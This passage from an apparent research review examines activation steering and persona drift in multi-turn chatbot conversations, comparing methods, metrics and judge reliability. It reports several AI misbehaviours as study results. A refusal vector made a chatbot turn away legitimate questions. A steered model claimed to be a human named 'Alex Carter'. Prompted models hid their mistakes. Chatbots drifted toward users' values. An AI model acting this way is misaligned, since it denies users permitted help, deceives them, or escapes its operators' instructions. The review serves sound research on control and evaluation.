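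The researchers used the same LLM to choose steering strengths and to classify the replies by move, which could make the results look better than they are. But the LLM agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 73.9% of 500 generated replies, and the methods ranked in almost the same order under the human labels.

Combining vectors caused another problem. A separate vector for ending the turn cut the average reply from 71 words to 10, but when the researchers made it strong enough to shorten explanations, the rate at which the model produced an explanation on demand fell from 0.76 to 0.28. They now apply this vector only to moves that people usually make in a few words.

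### Locating empathy and politeness

The operator of a support chatbot is more likely to want empathy than queries. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) tried to find where in a model such traits arise and to steer only there. Their method, STAR, begins with short test dialogues whose next word shows whether the trait is present. For instance, if one person says "The floods destroyed entire villages" and the other begins to reply "That's", the next word could be "devastating" or "fine".

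The researchers ran the model on pairs of such dialogues and asked how much each activation contributed to the preference for the fitting word. Swapping activations between two runs one at a time would answer this directly but slowly, so they used an approximation called attribution patching:

$$\text{contribution}\approx(a_{\text{fitting}}-a_{\text{unfitting}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

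Here *a* is an activation in each of the two runs, and *m* is the model's preference for the fitting word over the unfitting one. The gradient estimates how much *m* would change if *a* changed. For emotional support and self-disclosure, the contributions were largest at layers 2 and 3 and in the last 15 tokens. For negotiation, they were largest at layers 2 and 4 and spread over the whole prompt. Chebrolu and colleagues infer that empathy depends on the latest message and bargaining on everything said so far.

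The test dialogues are too short to show whether empathy in a long conversation depends on a message from ten turns ago. Each is 50 tokens long, and in the emotional ones an instruction takes up the first 35, leaving only 15 for the conversation. Both runs probably began with the same instruction. If so, its activations were identical in both, and the formula gives identical activations a contribution of zero.

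To make the steering vectors, the researchers wrote one pair of sentences for each trait and had GPT-4 write at least ten more of each kind. The supportive sentence offers sympathy and a willingness to listen, while its counterpart coldly asks for the logical next action. For the emotional traits, they chose a strength of 2.0, which raised the probability of positive sentiment from 0.50 to 0.92 but also raised perplexity from 18 to 55. They therefore tuned a vector for empathy partly by how positive the replies sounded, although a good reply to bad news often doesn't sound positive.

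The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B on about 11,000 recorded text-message conversations and about 5,000 negotiations from the classified-ads site Craigslist. Three annotators rated 200 of the emotional replies from 1 to 5. Among single replies, those steered with STAR averaged 3.53 overall, against 2.76 when the vector was added everywhere, 2.54 without steering and 2.20 with a prompt asking for support. For fit with the conversation, the averages were 3.38, 2.47, 2.42 and 2.12, in the same order. STAR's overall lead was statistically significant over the prompt and over steering everywhere. Its lead over no steering was not significant, but that comparison had only 46 steered and 13 unsteered replies.

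### Does the effect build up from turn to turn?

Chebrolu and colleagues also report that the effects of steering "persist and compound across turns", which would support the prediction that a model treats its steered replies as evidence that it should continue in the same way. In 1,102 of the text-message conversations and 515 of the negotiations, they had a second model, Mistral-7B, continue as the other person. Llama then wrote two replies. The researchers steered neither reply, only the first, only the second, or both.

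For the text messages, the evidence for build-up is that the share of replies with positive sentiment was 0.33 with the supportive prompt and about 0.78 when the researchers steered both replies. But the share was also about 0.78 when they steered neither. Only the prompt's share was much lower, so steering cannot have caused the difference. The sentiment classifier may partly explain it, since it was trained on film reviews and could well label a sympathetic reply to bad news as negative. The claim that gains in expressed gratitude were some 20 times larger over several turns has the same weakness, because the larger gain is also measured against the prompt.

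Human ratings are inconclusive. Conversations with both replies steered averaged 3.44 overall, those with only the first steered 3.37, only the second 3.16 and neither 3.08. Each group had between 20 and 38 ratings, and no difference was close to significant after correcting for the number of tests. Conversations with only the first reply steered scored highest for naturalness, at 3.88. The researchers take this as a sign that a trait persists once activated, but 20 ratings are too few to support that.

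The negotiations are more informative, because here steering clearly changed the language. These are the percentages for four kinds of polite wording, with a last column that adds the separate effects of steering each reply to the unsteered figure:

| Wording | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Expected if effects add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 18 | 39 | 44 | 51 | 65 |
| Hedges | 25 | 34 | 43 | 48 | 52 |
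| Apologies | 10 | 19 | 28 | 36 | 37 |
| Indirect requests | 12 | 26 | 39 | 45 | 53 |

If steering the first reply strengthened the effect on the second, the figures for steering both replies would exceed the sums, but all four fall short. The paper's appendix contains a similar conclusion, that the effect "does not compound or suppress across turns", which contradicts the main text. Politeness may have hit a ceiling, as the appendix notes, though 51% leaves a good deal of room for it to increase.

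The table doesn't rule out that some politeness carries over. Gratitude was more common when only the first reply was steered than when neither was (39% against 18%), but if the percentages pool both replies, the first reply alone could account for the difference. The paper also uses its labels inconsistently, for turns in one place and for the two speakers in another. Steering did not significantly change how often the parties agreed or at what price.

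Switching the steering back and forth is a cleaner way to look for carry-over. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) does this by altering a single neuron to make a character cool or warm towards the other speaker. Over 24 planned switches of mood, three raters judged that the character moved in the planned direction 21, 19 and 18 times. When the researchers altered a random neuron instead, the counts were 7, 9 and 8. On warm turns, the character seemed about as distant as it did without steering, even though the history now included cool replies. This suggests little carry-over in that setting, although according to the paper it was not a test of equivalence.

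### An attribute out of place

The best of STAR's steered replies suit their conversations well. Someone confused by a work email got "You're doing great! Don't worry too much about numbers at first", which all but matched what a kind colleague might write. The worst replies failed in three ways:

- **Self-repetition.** Asked not to brush a question off, the model repeated its previous message word for word, saying it was fine and only tired.
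- **Invented backstory.** While the other person was sending news about beach plans, the model brought up some men who had been drinking all day.
- **Excessive warmth.** In a casual exchange about who was going sledding with whom, it wrote "You have grown up into such an amazing person."

Steering may not have caused all of these problems. Unsteered replies scored lower for fit on average, and small models repeat themselves and make things up even without steering. Excessive warmth is different, because the vector was built to produce warmth. A sympathetic friend would have sounded warm about an illness and ordinary about sledding, but the vector added the same warmth to both. Madotto and colleagues saw a similar problem in 2020, when their steering produced a gloomy reply to a pleasant plan to go hiking.

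Replies with such mistakes tend to score well on sentiment and word counts. *Conversations* (2025), an earlier study that used the same text messages, found that steering towards self-disclosure increased expressions of joy, trust and sadness, and both positive and negative language overall. But a count of emotional words would rise just as much if the joyful replies had gone to people with sad news.

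Chebrolu and colleagues conclude that a fixed vector pushes replies toward a trait whether or not the trait is appropriate. The tutoring results fit this conclusion, since the same vector improved explanations but made greetings worse. The results on conversational moves also fit, since steering worked much better when the researchers supplied the move that a person had chosen.

### Letting the strength depend on the conversation

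The usual proposal is to adjust the steering strength to the context. According to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), nearly all existing methods use one strength for every input. The paper instead proposes learning a second vector, which is used to calculate the strength from the current activations. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes several other designs, including CAST, which turns steering on or off, and MERA, which increases the strength the further the activations are from the wanted behaviour.

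*EnSToM* (Suh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) directly compares fixed and adaptive steering strength with a dialogue history in place. Its dialogues are about banking and are artificial, not recorded. The chatbot should answer questions about the task and turn away anything else. With only a prompt, Llama-2-7B refused 28% of off-topic messages and properly answered 94% of relevant ones. A fixed refusal vector raised refusals of off-topic messages to 80% but cut proper answers to relevant ones to 70%, so it also made the chatbot refuse legitimate questions.

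The researchers had noticed that the model's entropy, or uncertainty, at layer 16 was usually lower after off-topic messages. They used it to set the strength *c* for each reply:

$$c=\frac{1.5}{1+e^{\,5(H-7.5)}}$$

The steering strength is about 1.4 when the entropy *H* is 7 and about 0.1 when *H* is 8. With this rule, the chatbot refused 71% of off-topic messages and answered 90% of relevant ones. Part of that improvement would come from steering less, but entropy also helped to pick which messages to steer. Applying the fixed vector to a random 82% of messages would lead the chatbot to refuse the same share of off-topic messages but answer only about 74% of relevant ones.

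Entropy is an unreliable guide, however. Three layers further up, the pattern reverses, and off-topic messages have the higher entropy. Ministral-8B needed a different layer and a threshold of 3 instead of 7.5. The two distributions also overlap, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the method can steer messages in the overlap the wrong way. Shin and colleagues had also used entropy to set the steering strength, assuming that there is more scope to express the attribute when the model is uncertain. The reversal between layers suggests that entropy has no fixed relation to what a conversation needs, and that developers have to find a useful pattern for each model and task.

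Adjusting the strength also solves only part of the problem. Lowering it can stop a chatbot from being cheerful to someone whose mother has just died, but at zero strength the chatbot gives its unsteered reply. A gentler warmth would require a different vector, so the system has to choose which attribute to steer as well as how strongly. Avsian and colleagues do this for conversational moves, and they turn move steering off where they know it works badly, such as in replies to questions. Turning it off there raised the whole system's success from 0.67 to 0.75 in one analysis. They also describe a version whose strength varies with the context, but give no results for it.

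*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to personality. Before each reply, the model reads the situation and assigns each of five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, a number from −2 to +2. The software then adds the traits' vectors together, weighted by those numbers. In one example, the model plays a food truck owner who receives a friendly business offer while the queue is growing and the next day's preparation hasn't started. Without steering, the reply calmly welcomes the offer but says the owner needs to manage their time better before joining. With steering, the owner sounds harried, says they are swamped, and promises to think about it later.

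Across 800 such scenarios written by a language model, an LLM judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. The result was close to even for how informative and relevant the replies were, at 48% to 61%. A fixed vector for each character or an instruction to sound overwhelmed might also have beaten the unsteered replies in many comparisons, since the model had already identified what the situation required before any steering took place.

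*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) comes closest to the case of the mourning user. A small added network chooses an emotion and a strength for each of 500 questions drawn from counselling conversations. An LLM judge found the steered replies emotionally richer than unsteered ones, but this doesn't show whether a distressed person needs richer emotion from a counsellor, which would depend partly on the person's earlier messages.

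## Simulated conversations under constant steering

A reply steered inside a recorded conversation never becomes part of the history. In STAR's simulated exchanges, steered replies did become part of the history, but each exchange contained only two. An operator who leaves the steering on needs to know what happens after ten or twenty steered replies. Three experiments from 2026 ran these longer conversations, each using a different steering method.

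### A filtered steering vector over twenty turns

Xenos and colleagues designed contrastive covariance steering to remove what a vector has picked up by accident, such as the topic or length of its training examples. The method needs examples of several concepts at once. The researchers average the activations for each concept, then average those averages to get a common centre. The target concept's displacement from this centre, *δ*, is a rough steering vector, much like an ordinary difference of means. The next step looks for directions in which the target's examples lie further from the centre than those of other concepts:

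$$A=S_{\text{target}}-r\,\bar S_{\text{others}}\qquad\qquad v=P\,\delta$$

*S* measures how far a concept's examples lie from the common centre in each direction, and *r* sets the weight of the other concepts. *P* keeps only the part of the displacement along the few directions where *A* is largest.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, one for islands and one for cooking, and the examples about islands often mentioned food. The displacement might then be (1, 1). If the target's spread is 5 on the first number and 10 on the second, and the other concepts average 1 and 12, the differences (with *r* = 1) are 4 and −2. Keeping only the best direction leaves (1, 0), a vector for islands alone.

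In the conversation test, Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward five concepts from AxBench, including islands, textures and mathematical operations. They used six opening requests per concept, which gave 30 conversations for each method, and each conversation ran for 20 turns. The user's later messages came from a fixed list of follow-ups that named no subject and made sense only in context. Replies were limited to 300 tokens, and the software kept the cache between turns, including the altered entries. An LLM judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a reply counted as a success if it scored at least 1 on both.

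| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

The figures compare the first three turns with the last three. (Linear-AcT shifts and rescales every number in the activations, at several layers, to match the target's examples.)

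Under the system prompt, the replies stayed fluent but the concept faded. The difference-of-means vector kept the concept as common at the end as at the start, but the language collapsed into repetition. The concept's steady frequency matches the prediction that a vector added at every token has a constant effect. The filtered vector's rise from 95% to 98% could be a sign that the effect builds up, but the difference is about three replies out of 90.

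Its lead over the system prompt at the end is also small. The gap between 80% and 71% is about eight replies from only 30 conversations, so repeating the experiment could easily reverse the order. Its advantage over the difference of means is much clearer. But that vector already failed on almost two thirds of replies at the start, so its collapse may be due more to the poor vector than to constant steering.

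### Why steered text repeats itself

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) offers two explanations for repetition under steering. The push can accumulate from token to token and carry the activations outside the range the model normally produces. Steering also lowers the probability of the words that would otherwise be most likely, and the model may then repeat itself. In tests with a small Gemma model, raising the steering strength had less and less effect on the attribute, while repetition rose sharply beyond the strength the researchers had chosen.

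Bad text in the conversation history makes more bad text likely, even without steering. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) had a model write long stretches of sea fiction in the style of Joseph Conrad, with the storm following a planned course on the Beaufort wind scale. Some passages lost track of the story or became incoherent, and at least one broke off to give a suicide helpline number. An LLM judge rated 82% of unsteered continuations as clean when the preceding passages were all clean, compared with 28% when they had all degenerated.

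The same study found that 65% of passages degenerated under constant steering, 58% when the steering strength adapted to the text, 50% with no steering and 44% with prompting alone. Much of the degeneration therefore comes from writing at length, and steering adds to it. In a conversation, a method that spoils only a few early replies could spoil many later ones.

The cache may also contribute, depending on how often the software edits it. *VERS* (2026) cites work in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. Its own method adds a vector only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times in a long answer, to make a reasoning model express less doubt. At the fiftieth paragraph, steering still removed at least 99% of the detected doubt. A direct test found that the edited cache entries changed later tokens very little. The setting was one long answer rather than a conversation,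 but the results suggest that the effect of occasional edits can last without building up.

Xenos and colleagues always took the most probable token and set no penalty for repetition, which may also have caused some of the repetition in their experiment. A model run this way gets stuck in loops more easily than one that picks tokens at random, as many chatbots do. The fall from 36% to 10% may therefore overstate the problem for a deployed chatbot.

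### A network that reads the instruction at every token

*DIAL* trains an add-on network, called an adapter, to imitate classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates an instruction's effect. During training, the steered model writes text, and the software computes the guided probabilities for that text at many levels between 0.5 and 2, where 1 is ordinary prompting. It then adjusts the adapter to bring the steered model's probabilities closer to the guided ones. After training, the model runs once per token instead of twice, and the instruction goes into the adapter instead of the prompt.

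At each token, the adapter reads the instruction and the 16 most recent altered activations. From these it computes a direction *u* and a threshold *τ*, which depends on the chosen level:

$$h'=h+\max\big(0,\;\tau-u\cdot h\big)\,u$$

This step moves the activation *h* just far enough to reach the threshold, or leaves it unchanged if it already does. A further step adjusts the length of the resulting vector. At high levels, the adapter intervenes almost constantly. A version trained on a wider range of instructions altered 33% of the tokens in Gemma-2-9B's replies at level 0.5 and 93% at level 2.

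In vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users, Gemma-2-9B ran at 96% to 99% of its normal output speed with the adapter, compared with 41% to 86% under classifier-free guidance. With 32 or more requests at once, the first token of a reply took 17% to 45% longer to appear, because the adapter also edits every token of the prompt. That delay could matter more in a long conversation if the software reprocesses the history before each reply.

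On single requests from AxBench, the adapter at level 2 did about as well as prompting, with 1.04 against 1.06 on concepts left out of its training. To test it in conversation, the researchers joined the ten requests for each concept, which have nothing to do with each other, into one conversation of ten turns. All replies stayed in the history. For comparison, they put an instruction in the first user message and left it out of the later ones. In a further test, they repeated the instruction in every message. Two LLM judges scored how well each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2:

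| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Instruction in first message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Instruction in every message | – | – | 1.27 |
| Instruction in every message, plus adapter | – | – | 1.62 |
| No steering | – | – | 0.16 |

The adapter's effect faded over the conversation, even though the adapter received the instruction at every token. About half of the loss came between the first turn and the second. Over turns 2 to 10, the steered replies scored 0.65 points lower on average than replies to the same requests asked alone. The request and the steering level stayed the same and only the history differed, which is close to the comparison that the single-reply tests lacked. The 0.65-point difference measures the size of the effect that Madotto and colleagues had described from reading replies.

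The adapter's training could explain such a sudden drop, whereas fading attention can't. The adapter had been trained only on single requests, so a conversation with even one earlier exchange differed from its training data. To test this explanation, the researchers retrained it with one to four unrelated turns added before half of the training requests. The retrained adapter's overall score, which also counts fluency and relevance to the request, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original's had fallen to 0.75 by turn 10. The longer training took 12 hours instead of 4 on one graphics processor.

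Steering may therefore work much better in conversations when developers build it from conversations instead of isolated prompts, the source of most steering vectors. But the adapter is a trained network, and nobody has shown that adding conversation history to the examples would help a simple averaged vector as much.

### Why the instruction lasted in one test and faded in the other

Xenos and colleagues still found the concept in 71% of late replies when the instruction was in the system prompt. In the conversations made up of unrelated requests, an instruction given once had almost no effect by turn 10. The two studies report different measures, but an average score of 0.20 at turn 10 means at most a fifth of those replies scored 1 or more.

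The position of the instruction probably explains some of this. Xenos and colleagues used the system prompt, which applies to the whole conversation, and asked for the concept "throughout your responses". The model may read an instruction in the first user message as part of the first request. The score had already fallen by more than half at the second turn, when only one reply and one new request had followed the instruction. That is early for attention decay, but it is what we would expect if the model treated the instruction as applying only to the first request.

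The later messages also asked for different things. A reply to a follow-up on the same subject would normally build on the last reply, which already contained the concept. If the first reply was a recipe full of islands, expanding on it would naturally bring in more islands. There is no such reason for islands to appear in an answer to a new question about tax returns. In the belief model, earlier replies are evidence for the concept in both cases, but presumably weaker evidence when the subject changes.

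Neither study varied the position of the instruction and the kind of follow-up separately, and they used different models, so we can't tell how much each factor matters. An operator can deal with both by repeating the instruction, which is also a fairer comparison with the adapter. By turn 10, repeated instructions scored 1.34 overall, far above the original adapter's 0.75 and about level with the version trained on longer contexts. Combining the original adapter with repeated instructions gave 1.47.

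### Steering only when an activation falls short

A fixed vector keeps pushing even when the reply already shows the attribute. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared such a push with two methods that act only when they detect a shortfall. They first trained a simple classifier to tell the activations of honest replies from those of dishonest ones. The classifier supplies a direction *v̂* and a boundary *m* between the two groups. For each token, the software measures how far the activation points in that direction (*ρ*) and then applies one of three rules:

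$$\text{Fixed push:}\quad h'=h+\alpha v$$

$$\text{Move to target:}\quad h'=h+(s-\rho)\,\hat v\quad\text{if }\rho<m$$

$$\text{Mirror:}\quad h'=h+2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v\quad\text{if }\rho<m$$

The target *s* is a fixed point on the honest side. The mirror method instead moves each token below the boundary in proportion to its distance from the boundary. If the boundary is at 10 and *α* is 1, a token at 4 moves to 16, a token at 9 moves to 11, and a token at 12 stays where it is. In their conversations, the researchers set *α* to 3 or 4, which moves tokens below the boundary well past their mirror points. Activation capping, which keeps activations within their usual range, follows a similar principle.

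The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B an adverse system prompt, which told it to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive of people in distress, and used steering to counteract it. This is a harder task than adding cheerfulness to a neutral chatbot, because the context contains an explicit instruction against the attribute. On single replies, an LLM judge gave these scores out of 100:

| Condition | Honesty | Compassion |
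|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the trait, no steering | 93 | 81 |
| Adverse prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 |
| Adverse prompt, fixed push | 75 | 78 |
| Adverse prompt, move to target | 77 | 75 |
| Adverse prompt, mirror | 62 | 71 |

In these tests, the software steered every token, including the system prompt and the user's message. When it steered only the reply, the fixed push raised honesty to just 38 and compassion to 62. Much of the effect came from changing how the model represented the text before its reply. That helps when the earlier text is a bad instruction, but it also changes how the model represents the user's account of their problem, as PPLM's edits to the cache did.

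The researchers kept steering every token in the conversations. In 20 honesty scenarios, the model played someone responsible for a failure, such as a software leak or a corporate scandal, and a user asked about a different part of the failure in each of five turns. In 40 ten-turn compassion conversations, an unsteered copy of Llama played an overwhelmed person seeking support.

All three methods restored honesty and compassion throughout the conversations. The text stayed coherent in the honesty scenarios, but in the longer compassion conversations, coherence declined under the fixed push and stayed high under the other two methods.

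To measure repetition across turns, Herbster and colleagues counted sentences close in meaning to an earlier one and four-token sequences that had already appeared. The fixed push caused the most repetition and the mirror method the least. Because this kind of repetition rises in any long conversation, the comparison that matters is with an unsteered model. In the honesty scenarios, the model steered with the mirror method repeated itself about as much as an unsteered model with an honest prompt.

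Repetition within a single reply doesn't have that built-in rise. In the compassion conversations, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% under the fixed push and stayed stable under the mirror method. This may be because the fixed push kept the activations far beyond the range of ordinary compassionate replies at every turn, while the other methods brought them closer to that range as the conversation went on.

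How selectively a threshold method steers depends on where its boundary lies. On Llama, text that had nothing to do with honesty often fell on the dishonest side, so the move-to-target method steered it too. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, dropped from 82% to 66% under this method and by about 13 points under the fixed push. It dropped only about 3 points under the mirror method, presumably because that method barely moves tokens just below the boundary.

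This problem did not appear on Qwen3.6-27B, where the move-to-target method lost less than one point in the same honesty test. The conversation results carried over to that model, but the best layer was about halfway up the network instead of a third of the way. An operator who changes the model therefore has to search for the layer again and check where neutral text falls.

### When the user pulls the other way

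The follow-up messages in these experiments rarely argued against the steered attribute. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had a second model play a user with its own values. In each of ten scenarios about personal decisions, the user favoured one side of a trade-off, such as autonomy over security. The researchers steered the assistant towards either the same side or the opposite one. Each conversation had ten turns.

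To track the assistant's values, the researchers trained a simple classifier on activations and applied it to the conversation in a separate run with the steering off. This keeps the added vector from inflating its own score. Their measure of drift is the change from the first turn to the last. The table gives the drift towards the user's side for Llama-3.1-70B, on a standardised scale, when user and steering pulled in opposite directions:

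| Steered towards | User favours | System prompt | Prompt with reminders | Fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Power | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Power | Universalism | 1.53 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Self-direction | Security | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Security | Self-direction | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Universalism means concern for others' welfare, and power means advancing one's own interests. The reminders were corrective instructions that an LLM judge inserted when it detected drift. With the system prompt alone, the assistant's values moved towards the user's in all four cases, and they moved much less with the fixed vector. Part of this difference could come from the starting points, because a method that changes the first reply more leaves more room for later replies to drift back. Qwen3-14B showed no such simple pattern, and its values drifted strongly even without steering.

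In most conflicts, the side that matched the model's original leaning won. All three models leaned towards universalism and self-direction. Liscio and colleagues also found that activation steering in one direction made conversations incoherent, while steering in the other did not, so a vector that works well towards a value may not work when reversed. An operator who tests only the direction the model already favours will overestimate how well steering works.

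### How far to trust the scores

Xenos and colleagues chose the steering strength for each method by its score on the opening reply, and Herbster and colleagues also took their settings from single replies. The best strength for one reply tends to be close to the point where quality starts to drop, which leaves no margin for damage that accumulates. Weaker steering might have scored lower at first but higher by turn 20. The results therefore show how fixed vectors perform when tuned on single replies, and probably underestimate how well they can perform. Choosing the strength on whole conversations and reporting the results on new ones would be a fairer test.

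The 80% success rate for contrastive covariance steering is also a poor measure of whether replies fit the conversation. The researchers scored only the opening reply for relevance to the user's message, because the follow-ups made no sense without their context. After that, a fluent paragraph about islands counted as a success even if it ignored what the user had just asked. The share of replies that were also relevant is therefore at most 80% and could be much lower. The researchers could have given the judge the whole conversation, as Liscio and colleagues did when scoring coherence.

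Their instructions for judging fluency have a related weakness. The judge sees only the reply and must ignore the wider context, so a reply that repeats the previous one word for word could get full marks. The judge would catch loops within a reply but miss the repetition across turns that Herbster and colleagues measured. The 83% fluency figure for late replies may therefore be too high.

Xenos and colleagues checked their judge against 23 human raters, using 296 single replies. The judge's and raters' individual scores correlated at 0.55 for both concept and relevance but only 0.19 for fluency. The researchers attribute the low fluency correlation to lenient raters, who gave 77% of replies the top score, while the judge gave most replies a 1. With so many identical scores, there was little variation to correlate. The raters and the judge still ranked the five methods in the same order on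 the combined score.

This explanation is reasonable, and disagreement between a 1 and a 2 doesn't affect the conversation results, because both scores count as fluent there. The reliability of those results depends on whether people and the judge agree on which replies deserve a 0, which the correlation doesn't show. The study also covered only short first replies, and nobody compared the judge with people on a twentieth turn, where the text was most likely to have gone wrong.

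The researchers told the human raters to ignore whether the concept belonged in the reply, because raters would otherwise mark down "the out-of-place insertion that steering is designed to produce". That makes sense for measuring whether a concept is present. But people evidently notice when the concept doesn't fit, and a chatbot's users aren't told to ignore this.

Simulated users are another source of doubt. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared them with real people in 1,000 conversations covering 16 kinds of task. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while general-purpose models told to act as users wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback, revealed more about themselves and caused less friction.

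*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) supports this with a larger test, comparing 31 simulators with 451 human participants on customer-service tasks. It found the simulators too cooperative and too similar in style, which inflated the success rates of the systems under test. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), however, found errors in both directions. In its tests on retail tasks with people from four countries, simulated users made performance look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too poor on hard ones.

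None of these comparisons involved steering, so applying them to the conversation tests requires inference. A real person whose chatbot repeats the same comforting sentence for the third time may complain, change the subject or leave. A complaint could break the loop by giving the model new text to respond to, or it could prompt more sympathy. The fixed follow-ups that Xenos and colleagues used stay the same whatever the chatbot says, and a copy of Llama playing a distressed person may go along with the repetition. Simulated conversations can therefore show that constant steering damages text over time, but they give a poor estimate of how soon a real user would encounter the damage.

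## How chatbots drift without activation steering

Researchers usually judge steering by comparing steered replies with unsteered ones, but unsteered replies change over a long conversation. Suppose that with a steering vector, 60% of a chatbot's replies are cheerful at every turn from the first to the twentieth, while without it the share falls from 40% to 10%. The vector's effect grows from 20 percentage points to 50, even though the steered share stays the same.

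Researchers call all such changes drift, though they have at least three causes. The model may follow its original instruction less closely as the conversation goes on. It may adapt to what the user writes. Or it may imitate its own earlier replies, including the bad ones.

### The fading instruction

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* is the best-known early test of the first cause. The researchers gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different system prompts and let them talk for eight rounds, with one copy playing the user. They wrote 100 system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", each with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1, for instance by detecting its language. After each conversation, they went back to every round, replaced the user's message with the probe question and had the chatbot answer it,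 so the probes never became part of the conversation history.

Over 200 conversations, the chatbot gradually stopped following its prompt. The researchers also gave the simulated user a blank prompt, and concluded that a competing instruction did not cause the drift.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* proposes attention decay as a possible cause of drift and measures the system prompt's share of attention in the smaller LLaMA2-7B. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, whereas simple dilution would predict a fall with every new token. The paper suggests that a model's own words keep its activations within a narrow region set by the prompt, while the user's words widen that region. The measurements come from only one of the network's many attention heads, and the paper acknowledges that they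 show only that attention and obedience fell together.

The researchers compared their proposed correction to attention with two other fixes: repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, and classifier-free guidance. All three reduced accuracy on the MMLU exam, so the comparison used settings that reduced it by similar amounts. Guidance worked very well in the first round but much less well later, much like the adapter trained to imitate it. The attention fix did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse towards the end.

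Like the now obsolete LLaMA2, current models drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

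The 1,200 conversations varied in which reminders the model received and how they were timed. The fixed schedule had three reminders. Under adaptive timing, the software sent a reminder whenever the score had moved more than about four points from the first rating. The model saw each reminder for only one reply.

| Reminder | Timing | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
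| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences saying to remember the persona | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences saying to remember the persona | Adaptive | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona description | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona description | Adaptive | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instruction about the symptoms that had changed | Adaptive | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers the period after the second rating, when the reminders began.

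Repeating the full description gives the model no new information, only a more recent copy of what it already had. That this helped suggests that the position of an instruction matters. The benefit was short-lived, however. Under the fixed schedule, scores barely changed between ratings when a reminder came in between, and fell by about five points when none did. (The second figure includes the steep decline at the start, before any reminders.)

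Adaptive timing had no overall advantage. With the same two kinds of text, it typically used four or five reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues point out that a system of this kind can react only after the persona has drifted.

The 87% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the model that wrote the new instructions could see ratings for the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure success. If the student had become too attentive, the model could ask for more distraction in the next reply. This is a sensible way to control a known list of behaviours, but it doesn't prevent drift in parts of a persona that nobody is rating.

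### Adaptation to the user

In the 2024 test, the researchers also scored how well the chatbot followed the instruction given to the simulated user, such as to respond with lots of joy. The chatbot never saw this instruction, but its replies matched it more and more as the conversation went on. The fading influence of the chatbot's own prompt cannot explain this, because that would return the chatbot to its usual manner rather than move it toward the simulated user's.

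A chatbot can also drift even without a special instruction that it could forget. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B moved from their default character, the helpful assistant that developers train them to be.

To find a direction for this character, the researchers had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each of them, which gave 1,200 replies per role. An LLM judge removed replies that did not express the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining replies and did the same for replies in the model's ordinary character. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

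$$v=\bar a_{\text{default}}-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\bar a_r$$

*R* is the set of roles that the model fully adopted, and each *ā* is an average activation. This is similar to an ordinary difference-of-means steering vector, except that the second group contains hundreds of characters instead of one opposite.

Two checks support the name. The researchers looked for the direction in which the roles differ most from each other, without specifying which role was the assistant. This direction was similar to the axis, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. Steering also had the expected effect. When steered away from the assistant end and told to act as a debugger, Qwen stopped introducing itself as a language model and claimed to be "Alex Carter", with over ten years' experience.

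Three stronger models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, took turns playing the user. The conversations covered four areas, with 100 in each, and ran for up to 15 turns. The tested model had no system prompt, and the researchers projected its replies onto the axis. It stayed close to its default character in coding and writing, but moved well away from that character in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

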